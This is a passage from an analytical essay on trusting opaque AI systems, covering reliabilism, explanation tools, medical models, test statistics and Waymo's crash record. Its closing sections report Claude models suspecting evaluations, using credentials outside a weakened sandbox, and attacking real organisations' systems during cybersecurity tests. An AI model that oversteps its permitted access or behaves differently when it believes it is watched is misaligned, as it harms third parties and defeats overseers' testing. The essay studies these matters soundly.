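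Patients in a clinic are often older than those in a trial, or have other illnesses, so doctors must judge whether the result of even a good trial applies to them. Knowing how the body works helps doctors decide, even if nobody knows how the drug works.

### Computational reliabilism

*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) offers a general theory of how people can be justified in believing results they can't check. It discusses computer simulations in science and starts from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition of epistemic opacity, under which a process is opaque to a person who does not know all the elements of it that bear on whether its result is justified. Durán and Formanek take this to mean that the person cannot access every step, or cannot check them all in a reasonable time. Someone who knows a processor's circuits could justify every step of a program that prints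 "hello world", but no one could do this for most scientific computing. If justification required this, scientists would not be justified in believing their own simulations.

To avoid this conclusion, they adapt Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism. On Goldman's view, a belief is justified if it results from a process that tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. Goldman compares this to an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes it more likely that the next cup will be good than a good cup that came by luck from a bad machine:

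P(next result good | reliable process) > P(next result good | unreliable process that got lucky)

Durán and Formanek put the computer simulation in the place of the espresso machine and call the result computational reliabilism. Goldman did not require people to know that the process is reliable, which would be little help to a hospital deciding what to buy. Durán and Formanek therefore add that researchers must have reasons for thinking so, and list four places to find them:

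- verification, which checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation, which compares its results with measurements
- robustness analysis, which looks for results that several differently built models share (their example is a pair of simulations of an influenza-like epidemic in Italy, one of which represents individual people)
- the history of earlier successes and failures
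- expert knowledge, which they consider weak by itself

This theory relies on a good deal of understanding, although people often present it as an alternative to understanding. It doesn't require checking every step, but in its original setting scientists still know what the steps are for. Verifying a simulation, for example, requires knowing which equations it should solve. There is only a partial equivalent for a neural network that diagnoses cancer, because nobody has written down the function it should compute.

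Durán later adapted the theory to AI. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) sorts the indicators of reliability into the technical performance of the system, the scientific practice behind it, and critical debate among the people who are to accept its results. It illustrates the debate with BenevolentAI, a drug-discovery system that identified baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. After other researchers reported that the drug increased herpes infections in certain patients, the team using the system improved the recommendation by advising caution for those patients, without anyone looking inside the software.

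For medicine, the main statement is Durán and Jongsma's 2021 article "Who is afraid of black box algorithms?" According to the summary in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, they hold that transparency can contribute to trust but cannot provide sufficient reasons for it. They also warn that a doctor may be justified in believing an algorithm's output without being justified in acting on it, so humans must stay involved in the decision. Their reply to critics, *Response to our reviewers* (2021), discusses whether computational reliabilism is necessary but not sufficient for trust. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), which extends the theory to teams of people and machines, states that reliability gives a person "defeasible reasons" to use an output, which other evidence can outweigh. This claim is weaker than the 2018 claim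 that belief in the output is justified, and easier to accept.

Durán and Pozzi raise two problems for their own position. A system that is usually right still counts as reliable after it has told a cancer patient that they are healthy, and it is unclear whether physicians may keep using it as before. Researchers also seldom have all the relevant indicators, so they may give too much weight to the few they have, which Durán and Pozzi call "the tyranny of the few".

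A third problem is that two works in this tradition disagree about the same sort of system. In 2016, researchers reported that a neural network could tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces with about 95% accuracy. Durán and Pozzi write that one can deem this network reliable but not trust it. *Beyond transparency* (2025), however, concludes that such a classifier is unreliable under computational reliabilism. The harsher verdict seems right, since no sound science connects the shape of a face with crime. But the disagreement suggests that the verdict depends on how much weight each indicator gets, and Durán and Formanek say they cannot offer a measure of that weight.

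Durán and Pozzi also argue that transparency leads to a regress. If a second program explains the first, someone has to check the second, perhaps with a third. This is a fair point, but it applies to computational reliabilism too. Durán and Formanek note that nobody should believe a simulation of housing segregation if its random-number generator isn't random. The parts of the process therefore have to be reliable as well, and Durán and Formanek admit they can't say where the chain ends. Everyone has to stop checking somewhere, so the regress gives no reason to prefer either approach.

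### Baron's dilemma and the alien device

Baron (2025), in *Trust, Explainability and AI*, examines what different kinds of trust require and concludes that explanations are not necessary for any trust in AI that matters. Baron argues that the kinds of trust that plausibly need explanations are inappropriate for AI, while the appropriate kinds don't need them.

Baron explained this reasoning in *AI, reliability and trust* (2025), an episode of the Australian radio programme Philosopher's Zone. If I trust a friend to look after my cat out of goodwill, I need some idea of the friend's motives, or I have no grounds for expecting goodwill. Baron thinks present AI systems have no minds and so can't bear anyone goodwill, which makes it a mistake to trust them in this way, whether or not we can explain what they do. It can still be reasonable to stop questioning a system, or to give it the authority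 to make certain decisions, if there is good evidence that it works. For a diagnostic system, doctors can gather that evidence by comparing its diagnoses with the diseases patients turn out to have, in several countries if necessary.

Baron uses a thought experiment to answer the objection that somebody understands how cars work, even if drivers don't. Someone finds an alien device in a field, and it recommends recipes that suit their taste. After using it for long enough, they can reasonably rely on it, though no human being could explain it even in principle. Baron agrees that an explanation would make it easier to rely on the device, but denies that one is required.

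Ning Fan replied to Baron in *Explainability Is Necessary for AI's Trustworthiness*. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, describes Fan as claiming that these systems are not appropriate objects of trust because they are opaque, and argues that Baron's case is stronger than Fan thinks. Fan's claim is hard to defend for every case, since it would seem to rule out trusting the alien device however many good dinners it had produced. But Baron's position, as Robertson states it, applies only where people have "a sound inductive basis", and its strength depends mostly on that condition.

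The condition looks easy to meet in the alien device example because a bad dinner does little harm and the user can taste every result. But if the user invites a guest with a severe nut allergy, a thousand good dinners are almost no evidence that the device takes allergies into account. Someone who knew how it chose ingredients would be in a far better position to judge. Baron could correctly reply that the inductive basis is missing here, but then the disagreement is about what makes an inductive basis sound, and understanding may be part of the answer.

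Baron also accepts that people may need an explanation to challenge a decision, such as a government agency's claim that they owe it money.

### What exactly someone would have to understand

The two sides often mean different things by "understanding a system". Kathleen Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2022) distinguishes three levels, which apply to a deep neural network roughly as follows.

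| Level of transparency | What a person knows | In a deep neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | How the procedure as a whole works | Largely missing, because training produced it |
| Code | How programmers wrote the procedure down | Available to the developers |
| Run | What happened on one occasion, with particular hardware and data | Developers can record it, but nobody can read through it all |

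When Durán and Formanek say that people can't survey a computation, they mean every step of it, which is close to the level of the run. Von Eschenbach wants knowledge at the level of the algorithm, applied to one decision. A complete record of a network's arithmetic would not give anyone a reason to trust the network, just as a complete description of a friend's brain would not give anyone a reason to trust the friend. One can therefore agree with Durán and Formanek that nobody needs to check every step, and also with von Eschenbach that somebody should know what a diagnosis depends on. Baron disagrees with both requirements, since the owner of the alien device has no transparency at any level.

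Creel thinks people should ask for whichever level of transparency is most useful for the task. She opposes treating opaque systems merely as instruments, partly because scientists then find it harder to detect artifacts, which are results that come from the computation and not from the world. A fault in a single machine can cause an artifact that even perfect knowledge of the algorithm would not reveal.

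### Whether running the model is enough

Shen (2022) claims in the subtitle of *Trust in AI* that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, while interaction with the black box is both. Shen divides people's access to a model into four levels. At level 0, they don't know the model exists. At level 1, they know of it but can run it only to a limited extent. At level 2, they can run it whenever they like on any data. At level 3, they can also see how it reaches its decisions.

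Like Jacovi and colleagues, Shen treats trust as a matter of contracts. The question is how likely the model is to do what a particular contract demands:

P(the model fulfils the contract | B)

Here B is all the evidence about the model's behaviour. A person at level 2 can run the model on any tasks and data the contract covers, and so can find out whether it fulfils the contract. Shen concludes that level 2 is sufficient, so level 3 is unnecessary.

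People who are allowed to run a model on any data may still lack the data they need. A contract about next year's patients, for example, covers people whose records don't exist yet. Shen acknowledges this, and says that people must then infer the model's behaviour from other evidence, that level 2 is sufficient "in principle", and that the effort in practice can be enormous. One of Shen's own examples shows how this inference can go wrong. Developers of early medical models tested them on patients from one hospital and concluded that they would work at another. The developers could run their models as often as they liked, but their evidence supported a conclusion only about the first hospital.

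Shen claims in the subtitle that running the model is necessary, but in the text restricts this claim to "many real problems". Engineers can trust a short program after reading it, but for long programs they need tests. Shen quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who warned readers about bugs in some code because he had "only proved it correct, not tried it". His warning is a good reason not to rely on a complex system that somebody has analysed but never tested.

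Shen also appeals to a mathematical result that some questions about a program can be answered only by running it. That argument is weaker, because running the program doesn't always answer them either. If a program is still running after an hour, you can't tell from that whether it will ever stop.

Shen's evidence B also includes facts about how a model works. Developers can design a network whose answer doesn't depend on the order of its inputs, and they can prove this from the design. No finite number of tests could establish it for every possible input. In another of Shen's examples, people analyse an image classifier and find that it uses spoons to recognise pictures of chocolate sauce. They can then predict, before showing it such a picture, that it will probably mistake a spoon without sauce for chocolate sauce. So understanding a model helps people answer the part of Shen's question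 that is hardest to answer by running it, which is how it will behave on unfamiliar inputs.

### Explanations that may not give the real reasons

Understanding is useful only if it is of the system people are using. Many popular explanation tools work by approximation. They take one prediction, vary the input slightly, and fit a simple model to how the answers change. Durán and Pozzi describe how one such tool, LIME, might explain a prediction that a patient has flu. It lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu, and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

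Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, argue that such explanations often do not give the actual reasons for a decision. They call the tools "insincere-by-design" and object that the explanations come after the fact, are not unique and are not sincere. More than one explanation can fit when, for example, nearly everyone in the data who sneezes also has a headache. A simple model that mentions only sneezing may then match the black box as well as one that mentions only headaches, and a patient who asked for the reason would get whichever explanation the tool happened to produce.

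This matters in practice because lawmakers want real reasons. A Canadian bill from 2022 would have required organisations to give people the "reasons or principal factors that led to the prediction". Babic and Cohen argue that after-the-fact explanations often can't meet such a demand, help people plan what to do next, or justify blame. Von Eschenbach's argument has the same problem. If trust requires knowing why a system reached a decision, a plausible story about the decision isn't enough, and it may mislead people into thinking they know the reason.

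Babic and Cohen still recommend considering models that people can understand by reading them directly, such as linear regressions and small decision trees, and admitting openly that these are sometimes less accurate. *Justifiability and AI* proposes a different aim, which relies on distinguishing the reasons that motivated a decision from the reasons that count in favour of it. A bank could show that refusing a loan was justified without knowing what led the algorithm to refuse it. That may be enough to judge a single refusal, but it gives little idea of what the algorithm will do with the next applicant.

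### Knowing which cases are similar

As the swindler's small repayments showed, a good record is a guide only to similar cases. Durán and Formanek likewise expect a reliable process to stay reliable in similar situations, other things being equal. But every new case differs from the old ones in some ways. A new patient may arrive on a different day of the week, live in a different city, or have had a scan on a different machine. Most of these differences are harmless, but a few ruin the result.

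A system's record can show which differences matter, as long as the record includes them. If a system did equally well on scans from five makes of machine, the make probably isn't important. If all the scans came from one make, the success rate would be the same whether or not the system fails on the others, and ten thousand more scans from that make would not help. People then need some other reason to think that the make does or doesn't matter, and knowing what the system responds to can supply one. A system that responds to the outline of a tumour may well keep working on scans from another make, while one that responds to the brightness of the image may not.

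This seems a better argument for understanding than von Eschenbach's, because it applies to plain reliance and needs no particular theory of trust. It doesn't show that understanding is always necessary. Someone could instead test the system on scans from the other machines. People who think they know the mechanism can also be wrong, as the surgeons were about mastectomy. Understanding matters most when new cases differ from the old ones in a way that never came up in the record and that nobody can test.

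### The pneumonia model that learned asthma was good for patients

In the mid-1990s, a project on pneumonia produced a case of this kind. Researchers wanted to estimate each patient's risk of dying, which could help hospitals decide whom to admit. They compared a neural network with logistic regression, a much simpler method that gives each feature of the patient a weight and adds up the weights. In a class presentation on the later research, Verma and Gill report that the neural network scored 0.86 and the regression 0.77. The score is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so guessing would score 0.5.

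By this measure the neural network was clearly better. But researchers had also trained a model that produced readable rules, and one was that pneumonia patients with asthma had a *lower* risk of dying, even though asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Caruana (2017), a Microsoft researcher, explained the rule in a talk. People with asthma tend to seek care sooner. Doctors also consider them at very high risk when they get pneumonia, so they treat them aggressively and often send them to intensive care. This treatment brings their death rate below that of other patients.

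The pattern in the data was real, and the neural network had probably learned it too. If a hospital had used the network to decide whom to admit, it might have sent people with asthma home without the treatment that was keeping them alive. The researchers chose the logistic regression, whose weight for asthma they could easily correct.

The accuracy score could not have revealed the danger. Researchers calculate it from patients who received the usual care, and for those patients a low risk for asthma was correct. The network was estimating the first of these quantities, while the decision about admission depends on the second:

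P(death | asthma, usual care)

P(death | asthma, sent home)

The treatment of people with asthma had hardly varied in the record, and using the model would have changed that treatment. A larger test set of the same kind would only have confirmed that the network was accurate.

Some critics of the demand for interpretability argue instead that the network correctly predicted what it had learned to predict, and that the mistake would have been to use it for something else. A hospital could safely use it to find the patients most likely to die despite the usual care, who might benefit from extra treatment. Anyone who had asked how doctors treated the patients in the data could have seen the problem without reading any rules.

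That is correct, but somebody has to think of asking. Caruana thinks that most data contain unexpected "landmines" and that fully understanding the data is much too difficult. Reading the rules drew attention to a problem that nobody had been looking for, but only because the readers knew some medicine. The researchers read a different model for the same task and inferred what the neural network had probably learned, without inspecting the network itself.

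The readable rules did not reveal everything either. Caruana, Koch and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to the pneumonia problem with a newer kind of model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature and for some pairs of features:

log-odds of death = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + f₁₂(age, asthma) + …

A doctor can see from each curve how a feature changes the predicted risk. The curves showed that the model had also learned to treat chest pain and heart disease as signs of lower risk. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* adds that the 1990s neural network had probably learned these patterns too, but nobody knew because the rule-based model had no rules about them. If the researchers had corrected the network only for asthma and put it into use, two similar faults would probably have remained.

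According to the same abstract, the newer models appear to be as accurate as neural networks on healthcare problems, so a hospital would no longer have to choose between accuracy and readability, as the project did in the 1990s. Babic and Cohen's warning about lost accuracy still holds for other tasks, probably including reading images, because a doctor can't interpret a single pixel on its own.

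Someone who can edit a model still needs to know what to change it to. The data contained few if any asthma patients who had received the same care as everyone else, so nobody could calculate the correct risk from it. Caruana points out that collecting the right data would be unethical, because doctors would have to withhold intensive care from people who need it. The researchers therefore had to rely on what doctors already knew about asthma.

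## What tests and records of use show about reliability

The pneumonia researchers knew how well their neural network performed on patients who had received the usual care, because they had checked its predictions against what happened to those patients. Counting successes and failures is the most direct way to measure reliability, and it works even on systems that nobody can explain. How much a count shows depends on the number of cases and where they came from.

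### What a clean test record establishes

Suppose a hospital tests a program on 3,000 scans and it makes no mistakes. Its failure rate may still be above zero, since a program that fails on average once in 10,000 scans would pass the same test about three times out of four. It is more useful to ask how high the failure rate could be before a perfect result became surprising.

Let p be the probability that the program fails on any one run. It then succeeds with probability 1 − p. If the runs are independent, the probability of n successes in a row is

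P(no failures in n runs) = (1 − p)ⁿ

Statisticians often treat a result as surprising if it had less than a 5% chance of happening. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

When a program passes every one of a set of randomly chosen tests, statisticians can estimate the 95% upper limit on its failure rate by dividing three by the number of tests, a shortcut called the rule of three. For 3,000 clean runs, the limit is about 1 failure in 1,000. A program that failed more often than that would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every test. A failure rate within this limit could still mean as many as 10,000 failures if people used the program ten million times.

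| Runs without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in ten million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 30,000,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 | 1 |

Testers who always use this rule will set the limit too low at most 5% of the time. That does not mean there is a 95% probability that this program fails less than once in 1,000 runs. The limit is an upper bound rather than an estimate, and the true failure rate may be much lower. Testers who want to be wrong at most 1% of the time need a limit of about 4.6/n. A single mistake in 3,000 scans raises the 95% limit from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 630.

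A developer who says a system "passed all our tests" without saying how many there were has left out the most important figure. Passing twenty tests without a failure is still compatible with a failure rate of about 14%.

### What the calculation assumes

The rule of three holds only if the runs are independent, the test cases are like the ones the system will face later, the system stays the same, and the testers notice every failure. Real tests often break several of these conditions, usually in ways that make the system look more reliable than it is.

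Runs are independent if the result of one does not make the same result more likely in another. Suppose a company tests a chatbot on 3,000 questions, but its staff wrote only 100 and produced the rest by changing names and numbers. If the chatbot tends to get all the versions of a question right or all of them wrong, the company has something closer to 100 tests than 3,000. The upper limit on the failure rate is then about 3 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000.

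For test results to show how reliable a system will be in use, each kind of case must turn up about as often in the tests as it will in use, even if the task is the same. Some critical software, for example, has a maintenance mode that lets engineers reach its internal workings. Years of ordinary operation may include almost no time in that mode, so they are poor evidence about what happens when someone switches it on. Even a rare kind of case can cause most of a system's failures. If 1 use in 100 is of a kind missing from the tests, and the system always fails on it, the system fails at least 1% of the time in use, even if it has passed a million tests. Researchers call a difference between the tested cases and the later ones distribution shift. The number of tests does not show which differences matter, but knowing how the system works can help people judge this.

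The rule also applies only to the system that the testers ran. Strictly, n returns to zero after every update, although a well-tested system probably deserves some credit after a small update. It can also be unclear which system someone is using. The AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026 with safeguards that block risky requests. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that when Fable blocks a cybersecurity or biology request, an older Claude model answers instead. A test of Fable 5.2 without its safeguards would therefore not measure the answers a biologist gets to blocked requests.

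Some failures are hard to notice. If testers notice only a fraction d of them, then visible failures occur at the rate d × p, and the limit becomes

p ≈ 3/(d × n)

Testers who miss half the failures and see none in 3,000 runs can claim only that the failure rate is below 1 in 500. Missed failures are a bigger problem with a program that writes plausible but false summaries of medical records than with one that crashes, because someone has to read the records to find the mistakes.

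Developers can also break these conditions by repairing the faults that the tests reveal and running the same tests again. A clean second run shows that the repairs work on those cases, but it is weak evidence about new cases because the developers had seen the tests before making the repairs.

### Why testing cannot establish extremely low failure rates

Even when every assumption holds, some reliability targets would take too long to demonstrate. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) write in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that some safety-critical systems had to have a failure probability below one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per hour. By the rule of three, showing this would take 3 billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Running 10,000 machines at once would still take 34 years, and nobody could change the software during that time.

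Two papers made this argument in 1993. One of them, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA, examined ways around the problem, including reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the history of debugging. As programmers fix faults, the time between failures usually gets longer, and a curve fitted to those times forecasts the final failure rate. Butler and Finelli found that these models still require excessive amounts of testing.

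Another way is to have separate teams write several versions of a program, so one can take over when another fails. If two versions each fail once in 30,000 hours, and they fail independently, both will fail in the same hour only about once in 900 million hours. In that case, a company could test each version for 90,000 hours and multiply the two failure rates. But programmers tend to find the same parts of a problem difficult, so their programs may fail on the same inputs. If even 1 in 1,000 of one version's failures coincides with a failure of the other, both will fail together about once in 30 million hours, thirty times as often. Ruling out such a small overlap would take about as much testing as the company was trying to avoid. Butler and Finelli concluded that nobody could show by experiment that the versions fail independently at these levels of reliability, and that the other arguments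 for independence were too weak to justify assuming it.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what someone should believe after a long period without failures. Suppose a person starts out treating every failure rate as equally likely and then sees a system run for t₀ hours without a failure. By Bayes's theorem, the probability that it will run for another t hours without one is

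P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If a system has run for 1,000 hours without failing, someone with no particular reason to expect a low failure rate can give it only an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing. They can be 95% confident only about the next 53 hours or so, one nineteenth of the length of the record. People with good reasons to expect a low failure rate can look further ahead. But to be confident of a billion failure-free hours after 10,000 hours of testing, they would have to have been almost as confident before the tests began, because the tests would add very little.

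Neither paper rules out software this reliable. A flight-control program may fail less than once in a billion hours, but nobody can demonstrate this by testing it before it carries passengers. People have to rely on other evidence, such as mathematical proofs, knowledge of the design or experience with similar programs, and each depends on assumptions whose chance of being wrong could be greater than one in a billion.

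Software testing is still useful. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, writes that the levels of reliability people can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest", but modest levels are enough for many purposes. Ashmore (2014), who worked at a British government defence laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that measuring software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require it, and Ashmore warns that engineers who only follow the standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

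Time is less of an obstacle to testing many AI systems than to testing aircraft. A company can run thousands of copies of a language model at once, so it could collect 3 billion answers in a reasonable time. But it would also need 3 billion realistic cases that are not variations on each other, and a way to notice a single failure among the answers. In practice, another program would have to do most of the checking. That program might make the same mistakes as the model, which is the problem the engineers had with two versions of a program.

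### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's driverless taxis are probably the best example of reliability shown through use. Their software relies on large neural networks, and nobody can fully explain every decision it makes. The Scientific American essay used a self-driving car as its example of AI that people cannot trust, and by its standard Waymo's cars should be poor candidates for trust.

Waymo (2026) compared its driverless cars with human drivers in the same five areas over the same period. The comparison covers more than 220 million driverless miles, up to the end of March 2026. Waymo's cars were in 94% fewer crashes that caused serious or fatal injuries, 82% fewer that caused any reported injury, and 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed. Waymo counted crashes no matter who was at fault.

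Percentages hide how many crashes there were. EVwire, a trade newsletter, gives the differences in numbers, and the approximate totals follow by arithmetic.

| Type of crash | Fewer than human drivers | Expected of human drivers | Waymo's own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 45 | About 48 | About 3 |
| Airbag deployed | 306 | About 373 | About 67 |
| Any reported injury | 707 | About 862 | About 155 |

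Three serious crashes are few enough for luck to matter. The long-run average for that many miles could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 9. If the figure for human drivers is right, that is a reduction of about 80% to 99%. The reduction in all injury crashes is based on many more events, so its range is narrower, at about 79% to 85%. Even the low end of each range is a large improvement on human drivers.

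The record provides much less evidence about deaths. If a fleet drove 220 million miles without a death, the rule of three would give an upper limit of one death per 73 million miles. The American average is very roughly one road death per 80 million miles, so even that perfect record would not quite show, at the 95% level, that the fleet had a lower death rate than average. It is reasonable to expect a car that avoids serious injuries to avoid deaths as well, but this is an inference from how crashes happen and does not come from counting deaths.

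The comparison also depends on the figure for human drivers. Waymo's safety hub uses human crash rates on surface streets, which makes the comparison fairer but provides little evidence about driving on motorways. Waymo calculates the results itself, but publishes its data and methods for others to check. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, supports the general finding in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, but warns that the official databases make such comparisons difficult. Companies have to report crashes of automated vehicles, but not how far the vehicles drove. Waymo gives its mileage voluntarily and other companies do not, so outsiders can't calculate those companies' crash rates.

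Waymo has also changed its software and added new cities while the miles accumulated. The 220 million miles therefore come from a series of related systems, and they are evidence that the current one is reliable only if updates have not made it worse. Steady results across versions and cities are some evidence that they have not. Still, a faulty update could affect every car in the fleet, whereas a sleepless night impairs only one human driver. A long record of steady average performance is weak evidence about how likely such a rare event is.

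Someone who gets into a Waymo taxi on an ordinary street in one of these cities can therefore have warranted trust in it without knowing why it changes lanes. The same record would be a poor reason to trust the car in a snowstorm in a city where Waymo has never operated.

### A sepsis model that did worse in a new hospital

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. Epic, which sells medical records software, offered hospitals a model that repeatedly calculated each patient's risk of sepsis and could alert staff when it was high. Epic developed the model on a large dataset of about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

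*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system. It used the same kind of score as the pneumonia project, and guessing gets 0.5 on that score. Epic's documentation gave scores between 0.76 and 0.83, but the model scored 0.63 in Michigan (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.64).

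Wong and colleagues also calculated how the model's alerts would have performed at a threshold within the range that Epic recommended. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays. The model would have missed 1,709 of these, about two thirds, while raising an alert in 18% of all stays. Only about 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, but these were only 7% of the sepsis cases.

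A hospital can choose a different threshold, and a lower one would have caught more cases but raised more false alarms. The choice of threshold can't explain the model's low score of 0.63, because the score takes every possible threshold into account. Chance can't explain the gap between that score and Epic's figures either, since the whole confidence interval lies far below them. The interval shows how much the result might vary if someone repeated the study on more patients of the same kind, but not how much it might change with different patients, different doctors or a different definition of sepsis.

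The definition of sepsis was probably part of the trouble. No single blood test can diagnose sepsis, so researchers have to choose what counts as a case and when it begins. If developers count a case as beginning when doctors start treating it, a model can score well by detecting signs that the doctors already suspect sepsis. That score may be accurate, but it measures something less useful than early warning. The model will look worse to a hospital that cares only about warnings that arrive before doctors act.

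The Epic sepsis model was a form of logistic regression, the simple kind of model that the pneumonia researchers had chosen because they could read and correct it. Hospitals could not examine the Epic model in the same way because its details were a trade secret. Wong and colleagues nevertheless compared its scores with what happened to patients in Michigan and found that it did not work there, despite its simplicity. There is far better evidence that Waymo's software is reliable, although it is much more complicated.

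Other hospitals can't assume that the Michigan result applies to them, because it also comes from one place. A hospital should run a new model silently on its own patients for some months before anyone acts on the alerts. The rule of three can help decide how long. If the hospital had only 30 sepsis cases in that time, it couldn't rule out that the model misses 1 in 10, even if the model had caught them all.

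### When a system can recognise a test

Unlike the sepsis model, some systems can detect when they are being evaluated. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced the cars' emissions while the tests ran. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Regulators could have repeated the laboratory test thousands of times and got a clean result each time, because the test itself triggered the lower emissions.

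Volkswagen's engineers deliberately made cars behave differently in emissions tests than on the road. AI models can develop a similar difference without anyone intending it, because they learn to pick up on details of their situation. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, or suspicion, that it is being tested. It undermines the assumption that test cases are like later ones, even if testers copy every other feature of real use. The suspicion does no harm if the model behaves the same with or without it, but it is difficult to find out whether that is so.

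Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, with looser safeguards for approved users. Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and tested whether the model would stay inside it. Pogorelec reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Claude Mythos 5. Suspicions of being tested also appeared in its output more often than in the output of other recent Claude models. Anthropic says this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

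One explanation of the lower figure is that the new model is much less inclined to cross boundaries. Another is that it more often recognises a test and behaves well for that reason. The violation rate in a test is a mixture:

test rate = a × s + (1 − a) × u

Here a is the share of scenarios in which the model suspects a test, s is its violation rate in those scenarios, and u is its rate in the others. If the model rarely suspects a test in ordinary use, its violation rate there will be close to u. The worst case for the tester is a model that never breaks the rules when it is suspicious, so that s is zero. If such a model were suspicious in 40% of scenarios, a test rate of 3.1% would mean that u is about 5%, still far below 39%. If it were suspicious in 90%, u would be 31%, and most of the apparent improvement might disappear. These shares are invented, but they show that moderate suspicion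 distorts the result only slightly, while near-constant suspicion can make the test almost worthless.

The real share is hard to measure because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. Anthropic therefore also examined the model's internal activity in a separate set of behavioural audits. According to cheema (2026), in the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the examiners found a connection between awareness of a test and a concrete choice the model made in 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts. The figures for three other recent Claude models were between 32% and 36%. In the post, cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of the size or direction of the resulting changes in the model's behaviour.

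That complaint seems fair, because suspecting a test could change a model's behavior in either direction. A model that is trying to pass will behave better when it suspects a test. But a model that thinks its surroundings are fake may behave worse, since nothing it does there seems to hurt anyone. In that case s is larger than u, and the test makes the model look more dangerous than it would be in ordinary use. Anthropic asks Claude to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. If Claude did so, s and u would be equal and testers could ignore the problem, but the instruction is not evidence that Claude does.

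### Incidents that pre-release tests had not predicted

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. In each test, a model had to find information hidden on a fictional network. It was told that it had no internet access, but the outside company that built the tests had misconfigured them and left the connection open. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, and in September it published an assessment of all four. It concluded that the misconfiguration was only part of the cause, because the models had also explained away evidence that they were on the real internet and recklessly kept pursuing the task when this could do harm.

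Anthropic writes that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. It had never run a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved by permitted means. The models had undergone many other tests, but more of the same tests would not have helped, just as more scans from one brand of scanner can't show how well a diagnostic system works on scans from another.

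Even finding the failures afterwards took several attempts. Anthropic first searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. It missed a fourth because it had overlooked a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, using a first scan to select 9.2 million for a Claude model to review, and found no other case as severe. The larger search is much better evidence than the first, but it depends on one Claude model recognising misconduct by others.

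The four incidents involved seven runs, four of which were the same test, with one model attacking the same target. Counting those four runs as independent failures would overstate how many different things had gone wrong, just as counting clean repetitions of a single test as independent successes would overstate the evidence of reliability. A single run can also mislead by chance. An internal research model stopped its attack once it realised that the target was real, but when Anthropic restarted it from earlier points in the transcript, it usually continued the attack.

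The incidents also show that a failure rate means little without a description of the cases it covers. The three incidents in the original search came from six runs, or about 1 run in 23,500. Anthropic later simulated the conditions of the incidents, and Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. None of these figures is the failure rate in ordinary use. Most of the original runs did not combine an open connection with an impossible task, while the simulation was designed to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic says it does not know how often conditions like those in the simulation arise outside tests.

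Evaluation awareness makes the results of the simulated exercise even harder to interpret. Whenever a model took a severely harmful action, it had expressed the view that the situation was fake in some way, and in the exercise it was right. A model that correctly recognises a simulation may be harmless in the real world. But the models in the original incidents had mostly treated the real internet as a simulation, and acting on that belief can cause real damage when it is wrong. The exercise can show that a model acts recklessly when it thinks its situation is fake, but not how often it will make that mistake in real use.

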